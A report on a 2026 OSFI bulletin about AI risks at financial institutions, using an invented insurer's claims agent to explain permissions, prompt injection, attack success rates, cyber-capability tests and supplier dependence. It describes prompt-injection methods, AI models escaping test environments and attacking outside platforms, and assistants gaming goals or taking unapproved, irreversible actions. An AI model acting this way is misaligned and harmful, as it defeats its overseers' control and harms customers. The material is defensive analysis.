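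Cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint advice in May, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They write that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, and they warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts up. If the insurer checks the claims agent's access at 8 a.m. and withdraws it at noon, an agent relying on the morning check could keep opening files all afternoon.

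The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A claims agent that reads medical reports and moves money exceeds that limit. OSFI sets no such limit in the July bulletin, and the bulletin's reading list omits the joint guidance, even though Canada's cyber centre co-wrote it two months earlier.

### The risks OSFI names

Besides excessive permissions, OSFI warns about shared and inherited credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is asking for access. The bank in an earlier example took nine days to trace a data leak because of a shared credential. An agent inherits a credential when it runs under someone else's login. If a manager who can approve $50,000 payments starts the claims agent under her own login, the agent can approve them too, and the records show her name.

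An agent with its own login can still be misused. In one of the joint guidance's scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has broad access to a company's files. Someone without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone uses to do what they couldn't do directly. The claims system could prevent this by allowing only actions that both the agent and the person making the request are permitted to take.

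Tool chaining means using several tools in sequence, with each result feeding the next. A sequence can do harm even if each step is harmless. The claims agent might have one tool that updates a customer's bank details and another that starts a payment. Together, they can send a customer's money to a thief. Reviewers can miss this risk if they check each tool separately. With eight tools, there are 56 ways to use two different ones in order and 336 ways to use three, so the insurer can't realistically approve every sequence. It can more easily avoid giving the agent both tools in a dangerous pair, for example by leaving changes of bank details to employees.

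The two remaining risks OSFI identifies are weak traceability, which makes it hard to establish what an agent did, and automated execution. An agent that starts a payment every ten seconds could start 360 in an hour, before anyone notices the first mistake.

### What each control does

OSFI combines its suggested controls into three measures, but they work in different ways:

| Control | In the claims agent | Main risk it reduces |
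|---|---|---|
| Unique non-human identity | The agent has an account that no person or other program uses | Shared and inherited credentials; weak traceability |
| Least privilege | It can read policies and start payments, but can't change bank details | Excessive permissions |
| Scoped permissions | It can open only the claim it is working on and pay only up to a limit | Excessive permissions; data theft |
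| Just-in-time access | It receives access when a claim reaches it and loses access when the claim is done | Permissions that stay open when nobody needs them |
| Short-lived credentials | Each credential expires after 15 minutes | Theft and later use of a credential |
| Allow-list of tools | It can use five named tools, and the system blocks all others | Tool chaining; misuse of powerful tools |
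| API gateway | Every request to another system passes through one checkpoint, which applies the limits | Automated execution; tool chaining |
| Activity logs | The system records each request and its result | Weak traceability |
| Periodic recertification | Every three months, the agent's owner confirms or removes each permission | Permissions that accumulate over time |

An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another. An API gateway is a natural place for the AI harnessing and approval checkpoints that OSFI also recommends, because it can refuse a request regardless of what the model outputs.

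The joint guidance recommends keeping a registry of approved agents, denying access to any agent not on it, and banning agents from changing their own privileges. When one agent passes a task to another, the permission passed with it should have an expiry time. Otherwise the insurer could limit the claims agent carefully and still lose track of the other agents it starts.

### A 90-day credential and a 15-minute one

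Suppose an intruder steals the claims agent's credential. In one version of the system, the agent shares an account with four older programs, and its credential lasts 90 days. In the other, the agent has its own identity and receives a new credential for each claim, which lasts 15 minutes. The figures are invented.

| | Shared account, 90 days | Own identity, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records within reach | 800,000 | 1 |
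| Possible payments | Any number, up to $25,000 each, to any bank account | One, up to $2,000, to the customer's account on file |
| Time before the credential expires | Up to 90 days | Up to 15 minutes |
| Effect of cancelling it | Stops the agent and four other programs | Interrupts one claim |
| What the log shows | The shared account | The agent and the claim |

At ten records a second, the intruder could copy all 800,000 records from the shared account in about 22 hours. Limiting access to 15 minutes would help, but that alone would still let the intruder copy 9,000 records.

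Narrowly scoped credentials also pose a risk if they last a long time, because they accumulate. If the agent handles 300 claims a day around the clock and each claim's credential lasts 90 days, about 27,000 credentials are valid at any time. An intruder who broke into the system where they are stored could use them all. If each credential lasts 15 minutes, only about three are valid at once.

The design also has to prevent the model from choosing what it can access. The service that issues credentials should take the claim number from the insurer's work queue, because if it took the number from the model's output, a manipulated agent could request one customer's file after another. The program around the model should hold the credential so that the model can't copy it into an email.

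Credential expiry is much less useful if an intruder controls the agent instead of stealing its credential, because the system will give the agent a fresh credential for every new claim and the agent will use it.

### How prompt injection works

An outsider can gain this kind of control through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads. It works because a model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and can treat text in a document as an instruction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such attacks are hard to defend against because they arrive in material that neither the user nor the developer controls. Insurers face this problem every day because they must read what claimants send.

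Suppose a fraudster submits a false repair invoice for $1,900 with hidden text addressed to the agent. If the agent uses the shared account, the text might cause it to send other customers' files to an outside address or make a series of $25,000 payments. With the narrow credential, the agent can't do either, but it can still pay the fraudster's $1,900 claim, because the amount is below the limit and the money goes to the account on file. Narrow permissions rule out the worst outcomes, but small frauds may still be worth attempting.

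The insurer can reduce the risk further by splitting the agent in two, following the joint guidance's advice to separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". One agent reads the invoice and fills in a form with the date, amount and policy number. The other receives only the form and starts the payment. The form has no field for an instruction to email customers' files, so that instruction would not reach the second agent, but a false amount still could.

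### How often attackers succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to misdirect 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew exactly which action they had to trigger and could see the agent's earlier steps, which a real attacker often can't. The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often they happen.

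An attacker who can try repeatedly is much more likely to succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's own results for Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower reported figure suggests that attacks almost never work in some situations and succeed quickly in others. An insurer should therefore test its own agent and limit how often one claimant can resubmit documents.

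An AI agent's vulnerability to attack depends as much on its setting as on its model. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the attack success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

Newer models are better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Even if the 129 scenarios fairly represented real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

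In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) showed why low success rates for known attacks can mislead. The Google DeepMind team notes that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for fewer than 1% of the attacks that people devised for the competition. But a more capable automated attacker could still misdirect even the most robust models tested. Resistance fell as the attacker improved, and models with openly available weights, including Kimi K3, did poorly. A finished product might do better against real attacks, because the researchers switched off Gemini's external protections and had each attack aim for one specific, harmless action unrelated to the user's task, which a model has less reason to refuse than a harmful one. The results still make it risky to assume that a model that passes today's tests will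 withstand next year's attackers.

Filters that screen documents for suspicious text can make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed also fell, from 89.5% to 54.4%. An insurer that used such a filter might have a safer agent that fails to finish nearly half its work. Attacks that adapted to the filter still succeeded in 13.2% of banking tests.

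Clear instructions seem to make attacks less likely to succeed, and they are cheaper. With an older model and no defences, *AutoDojo*'s attacks succeeded in 66.7% of banking tasks where the user left the choice of action to the agent, compared with 13.9% where the user fully specified the action. "Check this invoice against the policy and propose an amount" is therefore probably safer than "deal with this claim".

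None of the defences tested removes the need to limit the agent's permissions. If the insurer receives 300 claims a day, one in 1,000 contains an injection and 2% of those work, about two attacks a year will succeed. Each costs at most $2,000 and exposes one customer's file if the agent uses the narrow credential, but could expose 800,000 customers' files if it uses the shared account.

### Finding out what an agent did

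To succeed in the competition, an attack usually also had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply. An employee who reads only the claims agent's summary may therefore see a normal claim. The insurer needs a log from the gateway of what the agent requested and what the other systems returned.

Even an accurate log can fail to reveal misuse. In another scenario from the joint guidance, an intruder takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then exploits the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. Every log entry shows a trusted agent taking permitted actions. The claims log should therefore also record who asked for each action and which claim and documents led to it, so that a reviewer could see that the agent opened customer B's file while working on customer A's claim.

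If each claim takes 12 tool requests, the log grows by 3,600 entries a day. Nobody will read them all, so the insurer has to feed them into its security monitoring and have staff review the unusual ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' logs are often long and repetitive, and that tools may act outside what an organisation monitors. They recommend that agents be unable to write to the logs and that a person approve any request to delete them.

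The same records let the owner base recertification on which permissions the agent has used. If the insurer gave the agent access to flood claims during a spring emergency and the agent hasn't opened one since June, the owner can remove that access in September. The owner still has to use judgement, because a permission the agent needs once a year will also look unused.

### OpenAI's models reach outside systems

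On 21 July, eight days after OSFI posted its bulletin, OpenAI said its models had caused a security incident that Hugging Face had reported the week before. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI was evaluating the cyber capabilities of unreleased models. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reports that the company was testing two models. McCarthy Tétrault says the models got into several outside companies' platforms while trying to answer benchmark questions.

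The incident is weak evidence about how often an insurer's agent would break out of its limits, because a claims agent has a very different job from a model being tested for its hacking ability. It does show that a written limit on where an agent may go is only as good as the barrier that enforces it. The insurer should block every network connection the claims agent doesn't need, so that the allow-list isn't the only safeguard. Strict permissions for its own agents also don't protect the insurer from agents run by others.

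### Harm within an agent's permissions

An agent can also do harm with access it is supposed to have. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and it could not undo the change. The agency calls this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the literal goal in a way that conflicts with what the person wanted. The booking system may have been partly at fault because it accepted the changes.

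The claims agent could do something similar without breaking any rule. Suppose managers tell it to clear a backlog quickly, and it starts paying every claim under $2,000 that has a readable invoice. The access controls would work as intended and still allow each payment, because it comes from the right identity, concerns the right claim and goes to the right account. If the agent pays 100 such claims a day, averaging $800, and one in ten is invalid, the insurer loses $8,000 a day.

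A cap on total daily payments would limit the loss, and a delay before payment would give staff time to cancel. Neither would help if the agent cleared the backlog by refusing valid claims, because no money would go out. The first sign might be customer complaints weeks later, so the insurer has to check a sample of refusals as well as payments.

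## AI in cyber attack and defence

Under its fifth heading, "Embed AI into cyber security operations", OSFI says that AI increases the scale, speed and sophistication of attacks, for example through automated phishing and AI-generated exploits. It also says that institutions can use AI to detect, prevent and respond to threats faster than they could with traditional methods. There is much more evidence for the first claim, partly because researchers can easily score whether a model has broken into a test network, while attacks that a bank prevented are harder to measure.

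### How faster exploits change a bank's exposure

In an invented example, a flaw in a program that a bank uses becomes known on day 0, and attackers need 21 days to build a working exploit. The supplier issues a patch on day 3. The bank finishes testing it on day 8 and installs it on day 26, its monthly installation date. Attackers can therefore use the flaw for five days. If AI cuts the time they need from 21 days to six hours and nothing else changes, they can use it for almost 26 days.

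| When the bank installs the patch | Exposure if the exploit takes 21 days | Exposure if the exploit takes 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Day 26 (monthly date) | 5 days | 25.75 days |
| Day 12 (weekly date) | None | 11.75 days |
| Day 4 (emergency, with one day of testing) | None | 3.75 days |

Faster testing alone would not help this bank, because it holds the tested patch for 18 days until its monthly installation date. Even an emergency installation leaves the bank exposed for nearly four days, and for most of that time there is no patch to install.

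KPMG (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that over 99% of the thousands of vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when Anthropic disclosed its findings. Until a patch exists, a bank has to rely on other defences, such as access restrictions and barriers inside its network.

Attacks also become more numerous when exploits take less time to develop. An attacker who needed three weeks for each exploit would choose targets carefully, but one who needed six hours could try many more flaws against many more banks.

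### What AI models can do in tests

The most detailed public measurements of AI's cyber capabilities come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test from April. In one, the model had to find and exploit a weakness in a single system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

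The other test was closer to a real attack. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an intruder who is already inside must complete 32 steps to take over all of it. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

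Later models did better, and AISI built harder networks:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
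| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is the source of the May results. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six takeovers of The Last Ones could be partly chance. Completing Cooling Tower is clearer progress, since no model had done it before.

AISI also estimated the longest task that models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes an expert. In February it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by so much that AISI could no longer measure their limits, even with its longest tasks.

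The early networks were easy targets because they had no security staff and few defensive tools, and the models were not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Zero Energy partly closes that gap. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. Both models took over the network in every completed run without human help. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

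But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching. A bank's staff would have had several hours to notice the intruder. The result is strong evidence that banks can no longer leave security controls unattended, but weaker evidence of the risk to a bank that monitors its network around the clock.

### What attackers are doing

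Attacks on real organisations have grown more slowly than the test scores. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Organisations in several sectors reported attacks that combined security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC added that none of the exploited weaknesses were new.

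This evidence supports OSFI's claims about speed and scale better than its claim about sophistication. A bank that had installed its patches and removed old logins would probably have stopped many of these attacks, however quickly they came. The risk is greater for banks that have neglected a few systems without consequence so far.

### What defenders gain from AI

AISI staff have also tried AI in defence, using several frontier models over two weeks to look for faults in a test copy of AISI's research platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed several real faults, including a cloud setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This fault was serious, and earlier checks had missed it. However, AISI was reporting on its own systems and did not compare the results with what the same staff would have found without AI.

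Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as crediting AI with helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever".

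Each of those fixes protects a bank only after the bank installs it, which is one reason attackers may benefit from AI sooner than defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's AI agent can fail 50 times and try again, but if a bank's agent changes the wrong setting once, customers may be unable to pay for groceries.

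### Testing for misuse and choosing what to patch

One of the five measures OSFI lists under this heading is to include misuse of AI, such as prompt injection, in threat modelling and adversarial testing. Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system and how. In adversarial testing, staff or contractors then try those attacks. For the insurer's claims agent, the team might list a dishonest claimant, a hacked repair shop and an employee who wants to see a neighbour's file. Testers would then send the agent test documents like those each might submit, and check whether it opens a file or starts a payment that it shouldn't.

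OSFI also suggests using AI, including frontier models, to prioritise risks and speed up patching. Suppose a bank receives 200 patches in a month. A model could compare each one with the bank's inventory and identify 20 that affect critical systems or programs reachable from the internet. The bank would install those within a day or two and the rest on the usual date.

Choosing carefully also limits the outages that faster patching can cause. If one in 1,000 fully tested patches causes an outage, compared with one in 250 rushed ones, the invented bank has these options:

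| Policy | Expected outages a year |
|---|---|
| Test all 200 patches fully | 2.4 |
| Rush all 200 | 9.6 |
| Rush the 20 most urgent | 3.1 |

Rushing only the urgent patches closes the bank's most dangerous gaps quickly and adds less than one outage a year. This depends on the model choosing the right 20 patches. The bank could check the model's choices against the flaws that attackers later used, and have a person review any patch the model ranks low for a critical system. It should also protect the list, since a record of the bank's unpatched flaws would be very useful to an intruder.

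Organisations may have to patch even faster. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised them to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Patching is less urgent for systems that nobody can reach from outside.

International financial authorities see the same trade-off. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a letter of 28 August from Andrew Bailey, the board's chair and governor of the Bank of England, to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. Bailey told them to expect more vulnerabilities and faster patching, and warned of operational problems if firms didn't adapt their change, testing and recovery processes. He also stressed the importance of being able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning from empty machines.

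### Detecting and blocking abnormal behaviour

One of OSFI's measures combines detection of abnormal AI behaviour, prompt monitoring, output filtering and adaptive access, which tightens permissions when something looks wrong. If an AI claims agent normally opens one customer's file per claim and suddenly requests 30, the system could flag the requests and withdraw the agent's access to customer records until someone has reviewed them.

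A related measure is to feed AI telemetry, the data an AI system automatically records about its activity, into the institution's existing security monitoring. An unusual prompt or a new network connection may mean little by itself, but if both come from the claims agent within a minute, the security team has a much better reason to investigate. OSFI says combining the data would also allow faster, automated responses, such as blocking access or isolating a system.

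False alarms are the main difficulty. The claims agent makes 3,600 tool requests a day. If the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of them, it raises 18 false alarms a day, or about 6,600 a year. At the invented attack rate used earlier, about two prompt injections would succeed in the same year. Even if the detector caught both, more than 99.9% of its alarms would be false.

The right automatic response therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Pausing one claim for an employee to check does little harm, so the insurer can do it after every alarm. Shutting down the whole claims system 18 times a day would do more damage than most attacks, and an attacker who learned what triggered the shutdown could cause one on purpose. Before a shutdown, the insurer could require several independent warning signs or a decision by someone on duty, provided that person can respond within minutes at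 any hour.

MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) reported on 2 November that CIBC, RBC, TD and other banks were blocking AI agents, after US banks had reported unauthorised activity. If this includes agents that customers use to manage their own accounts, the banks are also blocking legitimate users. They may reasonably prefer that to guessing which agents have a customer's permission.

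### What an AI incident playbook needs

The fifth measure is to develop and test playbooks for AI incidents. A playbook sets out who does what, so that staff don't have to decide during the emergency.

AISI responded to such an incident during one of its own tests. On the morning of 28 July, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI says its team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI acted on the affected machines within about an hour of the alert. The agent had sent malicious code to an outside developer, who refused it, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI then scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

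AISI's staff are specialists who were testing a model's hacking ability, so an ordinary bank would probably take longer. Even in an hour, an agent can start hundreds of payments, so the claims agent's playbook should name someone on duty who can suspend the agent immediately, without calling a meeting. That person also needs to cancel its credentials and hold any unsent payments.

Staff should save the agent's prompts, model version and tool requests before anyone restarts it, because a restart could erase the evidence. Someone has to send OSFI the incident report within 24 hours. Others can search older logs for the same pattern, as AISI did, and decide which customers to contact. A rehearsal would show whether the suspend button works and whether the person on duty has permission to press it.

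### Canadian banks' access to the strongest models

OSFI advises using "advanced frontier models" for defence, but it is unclear who can get them. No Canadian bank has publicly confirmed that it has access to Mythos, and none of those asked in July would say, according to Stanciuc. The Canadian Bankers Association answered that banks had invested heavily in protecting the financial system and complied with OSFI's requirements.

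Canada was slow to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In April, a Globe and Mail column summarised in Stockwatch's *Globe says RBC, rivals should seek access to Mythos* (2026) said that Anthropic appeared to have overlooked Canadian firms when it chose about 50 US companies to try the model. techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reported that the American banks JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley had access, and that Bank of America was testing the model, according to a source. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported on 16 April that British financial institutions would soon get access.

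Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, confirmed in early June that the federal government had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme. *Canada Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing for Early Claude Mythos AI Access* (iPhone in Canada, 2026) reports that this would also give select Canadian companies early access, but does not name them. 何's *加拿大示警銀行業AI潛在網路風險 點名Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, has limited access for defensive work. No other available source names the agency.

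Royal Bank of Canada has said the most about its approach. GDN Online reported that Bruce Ross, the bank's head of AI, linked the industry's work on its own defences to the need to respond quickly, because attack methods can emerge as soon as someone finds a vulnerability. Ross did not say which models those defences use.

Restricting a model keeps it from attackers as well as from banks, but only for a while. In 2025, models that anyone can download were six to ten months behind the frontier in AISI's cyber tests. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports newer results, with a gap of about four months on narrow tasks and seven months on simulated networks. If the seven-month gap also applied to Mythos Preview, attackers could download a comparable model by about November 2026. A bank that received access in April would then have had about seven months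 to find its own flaws first, a head start that banks without access would lack. AISI cautions, however, that its earlier results do not predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made.

The restriction probably matters less to Canadian banks now than in April. Anthropic has made Fable 5 generally available, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models that took over Zero Energy, is also publicly available. But the public versions have their safeguards switched on, and filters meant to stop attackers may also block some of a bank's own security testing. The newer Mythos 5 was still available only by invitation when iTnews reported on AISI's incident.

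## Dependence on AI suppliers and shared failures

If an institution relies on a supplier's AI model for its daily work, an outage at the supplier can stop that work. OSFI warns in the bulletin's last section, "Increase resilience and manage third-party risk", that AI failures can disrupt an institution's critical operations or affect several institutions at once. It adds that suppliers may use AI to deliver their own services, so an institution can depend on AI it did not buy itself.

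### Three kinds of supplier risk

If the vendor of an insurer's claims software goes bankrupt, the insurer has a serious problem, but its competitors don't, and it can probably find another vendor. If the company whose model runs inside most claims software has an outage, many insurers have the same problem at the same time and may have no other supplier to turn to. And if a call centre replaces half its staff with an AI agent without telling the insurer, the insurer's emergency plans may rely on people who no longer work there, even though nothing has failed yet.

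OSFI's Guideline B-10 describes two forms of concentration risk. The risk is "institution-specific" when one institution relies too heavily on a single supplier, subcontractor or region for several activities, and "systemic" when one supplier or region serves many institutions. The guideline has no equivalent term for undisclosed AI. According to Blakes' *OSFI and FCAC report on AI use and risk*, OSFI and FCAC anticipated the problem in 2024, predicting that supplier risk would grow as vendors built AI into the services they sell.

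The usual precedent for a shared failure is a faulty software update, unrelated to AI, that the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers in July 2024. The update crashed Windows computers around the world. Wealth Professional's *OSFI and Global Risk Institute release AGILE framework flagging AI risks* cites an estimated loss of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. No attacker was involved, and each customer had made a reasonable choice in buying a widely used product.

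An AI outage might be easier to repair than the CrowdStrike failure, because a model provider can restore service for everyone from its own data centres, while CrowdStrike's customers had to fix many machines one by one. But a model can get worse without stopping, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in 2025 because of the bugs described earlier. Staff are unlikely to start an emergency plan while the service is still responding.

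### Mapping what depends on what

OSFI's first suggestion is to map AI responsibilities and dependencies, inside and outside the institution, to critical operations. Suppose a mid-sized insurer buys software for five processes from five vendors:

| Process | Vendor | Model provider | Effect if the model is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading claim forms | Vendor 1 | Provider A | New claims wait |
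| Screening claims for fraud | Vendor 2 | Provider A | Payments wait or go out unscreened |
| Answering customers | Vendor 3 | Provider A, through a cloud company | Calls go to a small phone team |
| Summarising medical reports | Vendor 4 | Provider A | Injury claims wait |
| Translating policy documents | Vendor 5 | Provider B | Some customers get documents late |

The insurer's vendor list has only the first two columns, and it makes the insurer seem well protected because no vendor handles more than one process. To fill in the third column, the insurer has to ask each vendor, and some vendors may have to ask their own suppliers. For example, Vendor 3's contract may name only the cloud company. *OSFI publishes report on AGILE adoption of AI financial institutions* (Ariganello, 2026) summarises a warning from OSFI's workshops that a disruption at one level of such a supply chain can cause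 losses for the institutions that depend on it.

Suppose each of the five processes is unavailable on 1% of days. If they failed independently, at least four would be down on the same day about once in 55,000 years. If outages at Provider A cause all the failures of the first four, those four are down together three or four days a year. Each process is still unavailable on 1% of days, so an insurer that measures them one at a time would not notice the difference.

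The map could also show the insurer that one of its checks is weaker than it thought, because Vendor 2's fraud screening and the software that reads the claim forms both rely on Provider A. If Provider A releases a version that overlooks altered invoices, both systems may miss them. Participants in a workshop that OSFI co-hosted in October 2025 suggested that when one AI agent oversees another, the two should use different underlying models.

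Much of this work should already be done, because the E-21 deadline for mapping critical operations passed in September. OSFI gave institutions another year, until 1 September 2027, to finish testing all of those operations, according to its letter on the guideline. The insurer may only need to add the model provider to its existing map and keep the map up to date when vendors switch.

### Whether a manual fallback would work

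OSFI also suggests testing scenarios in which AI fails or goes down, and setting up manual fallbacks. The FSB likewise accepts continuing a service by hand as a possible exit strategy if a supplier fails.

Suppose the insurer receives 300 claims a day. Before it bought the software, 25 employees read 12 claims each. Eight of them remain, and they handle unusual cases. In an outage they can read 96 claims a day, so the backlog grows by 204 a day and reaches 612 after three days. If the software can process 400 claims a day once it returns, it can work through 100 claims from the backlog each day and clear it in about six days.

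That may be acceptable under E-21, since the eight employees only have to keep the disruption within the limit the insurer set. If 60 of the 300 claims are urgent, such as those from families with flooded homes, the team can handle these and leave the rest. But someone has to find the urgent claims first, and the software may have been doing that too.

Several emergency plans may rely on the same people, which is a harder problem. The plans for claim forms, fraud screening and medical reports could each name these eight employees and still pass when tested separately. If Provider A failed, all three processes would need them at once. In B-10, OSFI already expects continuity plans to cover several simultaneous disruptions, and the insurer can use its dependency map to decide which ones to combine.

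The remaining staff may also lose their skills. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FSB named deskilling as a risk in its final report on AI adoption, published on 15 October. Participants in the October 2025 workshop had raised the same concern. It is uncertain how quickly this happens in claims work, but employees hired after the software was introduced may never have read a claim form without it.

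The insurer can find out by switching the software off for a morning every few months and having the team process real claims. It should measure both speed and correct decisions, and check that staff still have the logins, forms and authority they need. If each employee's average has fallen from 12 claims a day to seven, the eight employees can read only 56 of the 60 urgent claims. The insurer then has to train more people, hire some back or accept longer delays. Each option reduces the savings from AI, so the cost belongs in the original business case.

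### Moving to another supplier

OSFI suggests that institutions assess the "portability and substitutability" of AI services and report material concentration risks to senior managers and boards. This is the only one of the 33 measures that mentions boards. Portability means being able to move data or a program to another supplier, and substitutability means that another supplier could do the job. For cloud services, B-10 uses an American definition of portability, under which the move must also be possible "at an acceptable cost".

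An insurer that switches AI models can usually copy its claim records, but prompts and limits that staff have adjusted over months to suit one model are harder to move. The insurer would also have to repeat its tests before relying on the new model. With bought software, the vendor may be the only one who can change the model.

Changing vendors may not help either. If the insurer replaces Vendor 1 with a competitor that also rents from Provider A, it pays for the switch but still depends on Provider A. It would do better to ask which model provider a vendor uses before signing, and perhaps choose fraud-screening software that runs on Provider B even if it is slightly less accurate.

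Using more providers also means more models to test and more updates to follow. Workshop participants doubted that regulators could solve the problem simply by requiring diversification, because there are few suppliers and leaving them can be hard. They generally preferred to let firms choose suppliers for business reasons.

Competition may not reduce this dependence soon. According to the FSB's *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025), competition in hardware had increased since 2024 and new companies were offering more flexible options, but global technology providers also controlled more parts of the supply chain. Two models from different companies could therefore run in the same cloud company's data centres, and an insurer that uses one as a backup for the other should check whether they do.

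For high-risk and critical arrangements, OSFI expects an exit plan with alternatives, costs, timelines, interim workarounds and triggers for using it. An insurer could set the plan to start after four hours without service, or when the model's accuracy on a small daily test falls below 90%. The accuracy trigger would catch a model that has got worse without going offline.

### Suppliers that use AI without saying so

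OSFI's remaining two suggestions are that institutions extend their third-party risk programmes to cover suppliers' use of AI, and that they enforce "an obligation on third parties to notify if and how they are using AI".

B-10 has no specific provision on AI use, but OSFI expects contracts for high-risk and critical agreements to require notice of subcontracting and of significant organisational or operational changes. If an insurer's call centre contractor rents a model from Provider A, the insurer could reasonably consider Provider A a subcontractor and expect notice. If the contractor builds its own AI agent to replace half its staff, there may be no new subcontractor, and the insurer would have to argue that the replacement was a significant operational change. A clause that explicitly requires notice of AI use would avoid this dispute.

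Getting a supplier to accept the clause may be difficult. When OSFI consulted on B-10, several respondents said it would be difficult to impose the guideline's expectations on their suppliers' subcontractors. OSFI published its reply in April 2023, and the comments were about suppliers in general, so they are only indirect evidence about AI companies. Still, a small insurer that buys a model on standard terms probably has even less influence over the company that made it.

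B-10 allows for this in its section on standard contracts. In those cases, OSFI expects the institution to manage the risk in other ways, such as backup arrangements, and to formally accept any remaining risk where applicable. "Enforce" therefore overstates what a small insurer can do to a large model provider.

But notice of AI use also matters least here, because an insurer that rents a language model knows it is using AI. The measure is more useful with call centres, payroll firms and repair assessors, where the insurer may be an important client. A call centre that earns 15% of its revenue from one insurer will probably accept a new clause when the contract comes up for renewal.

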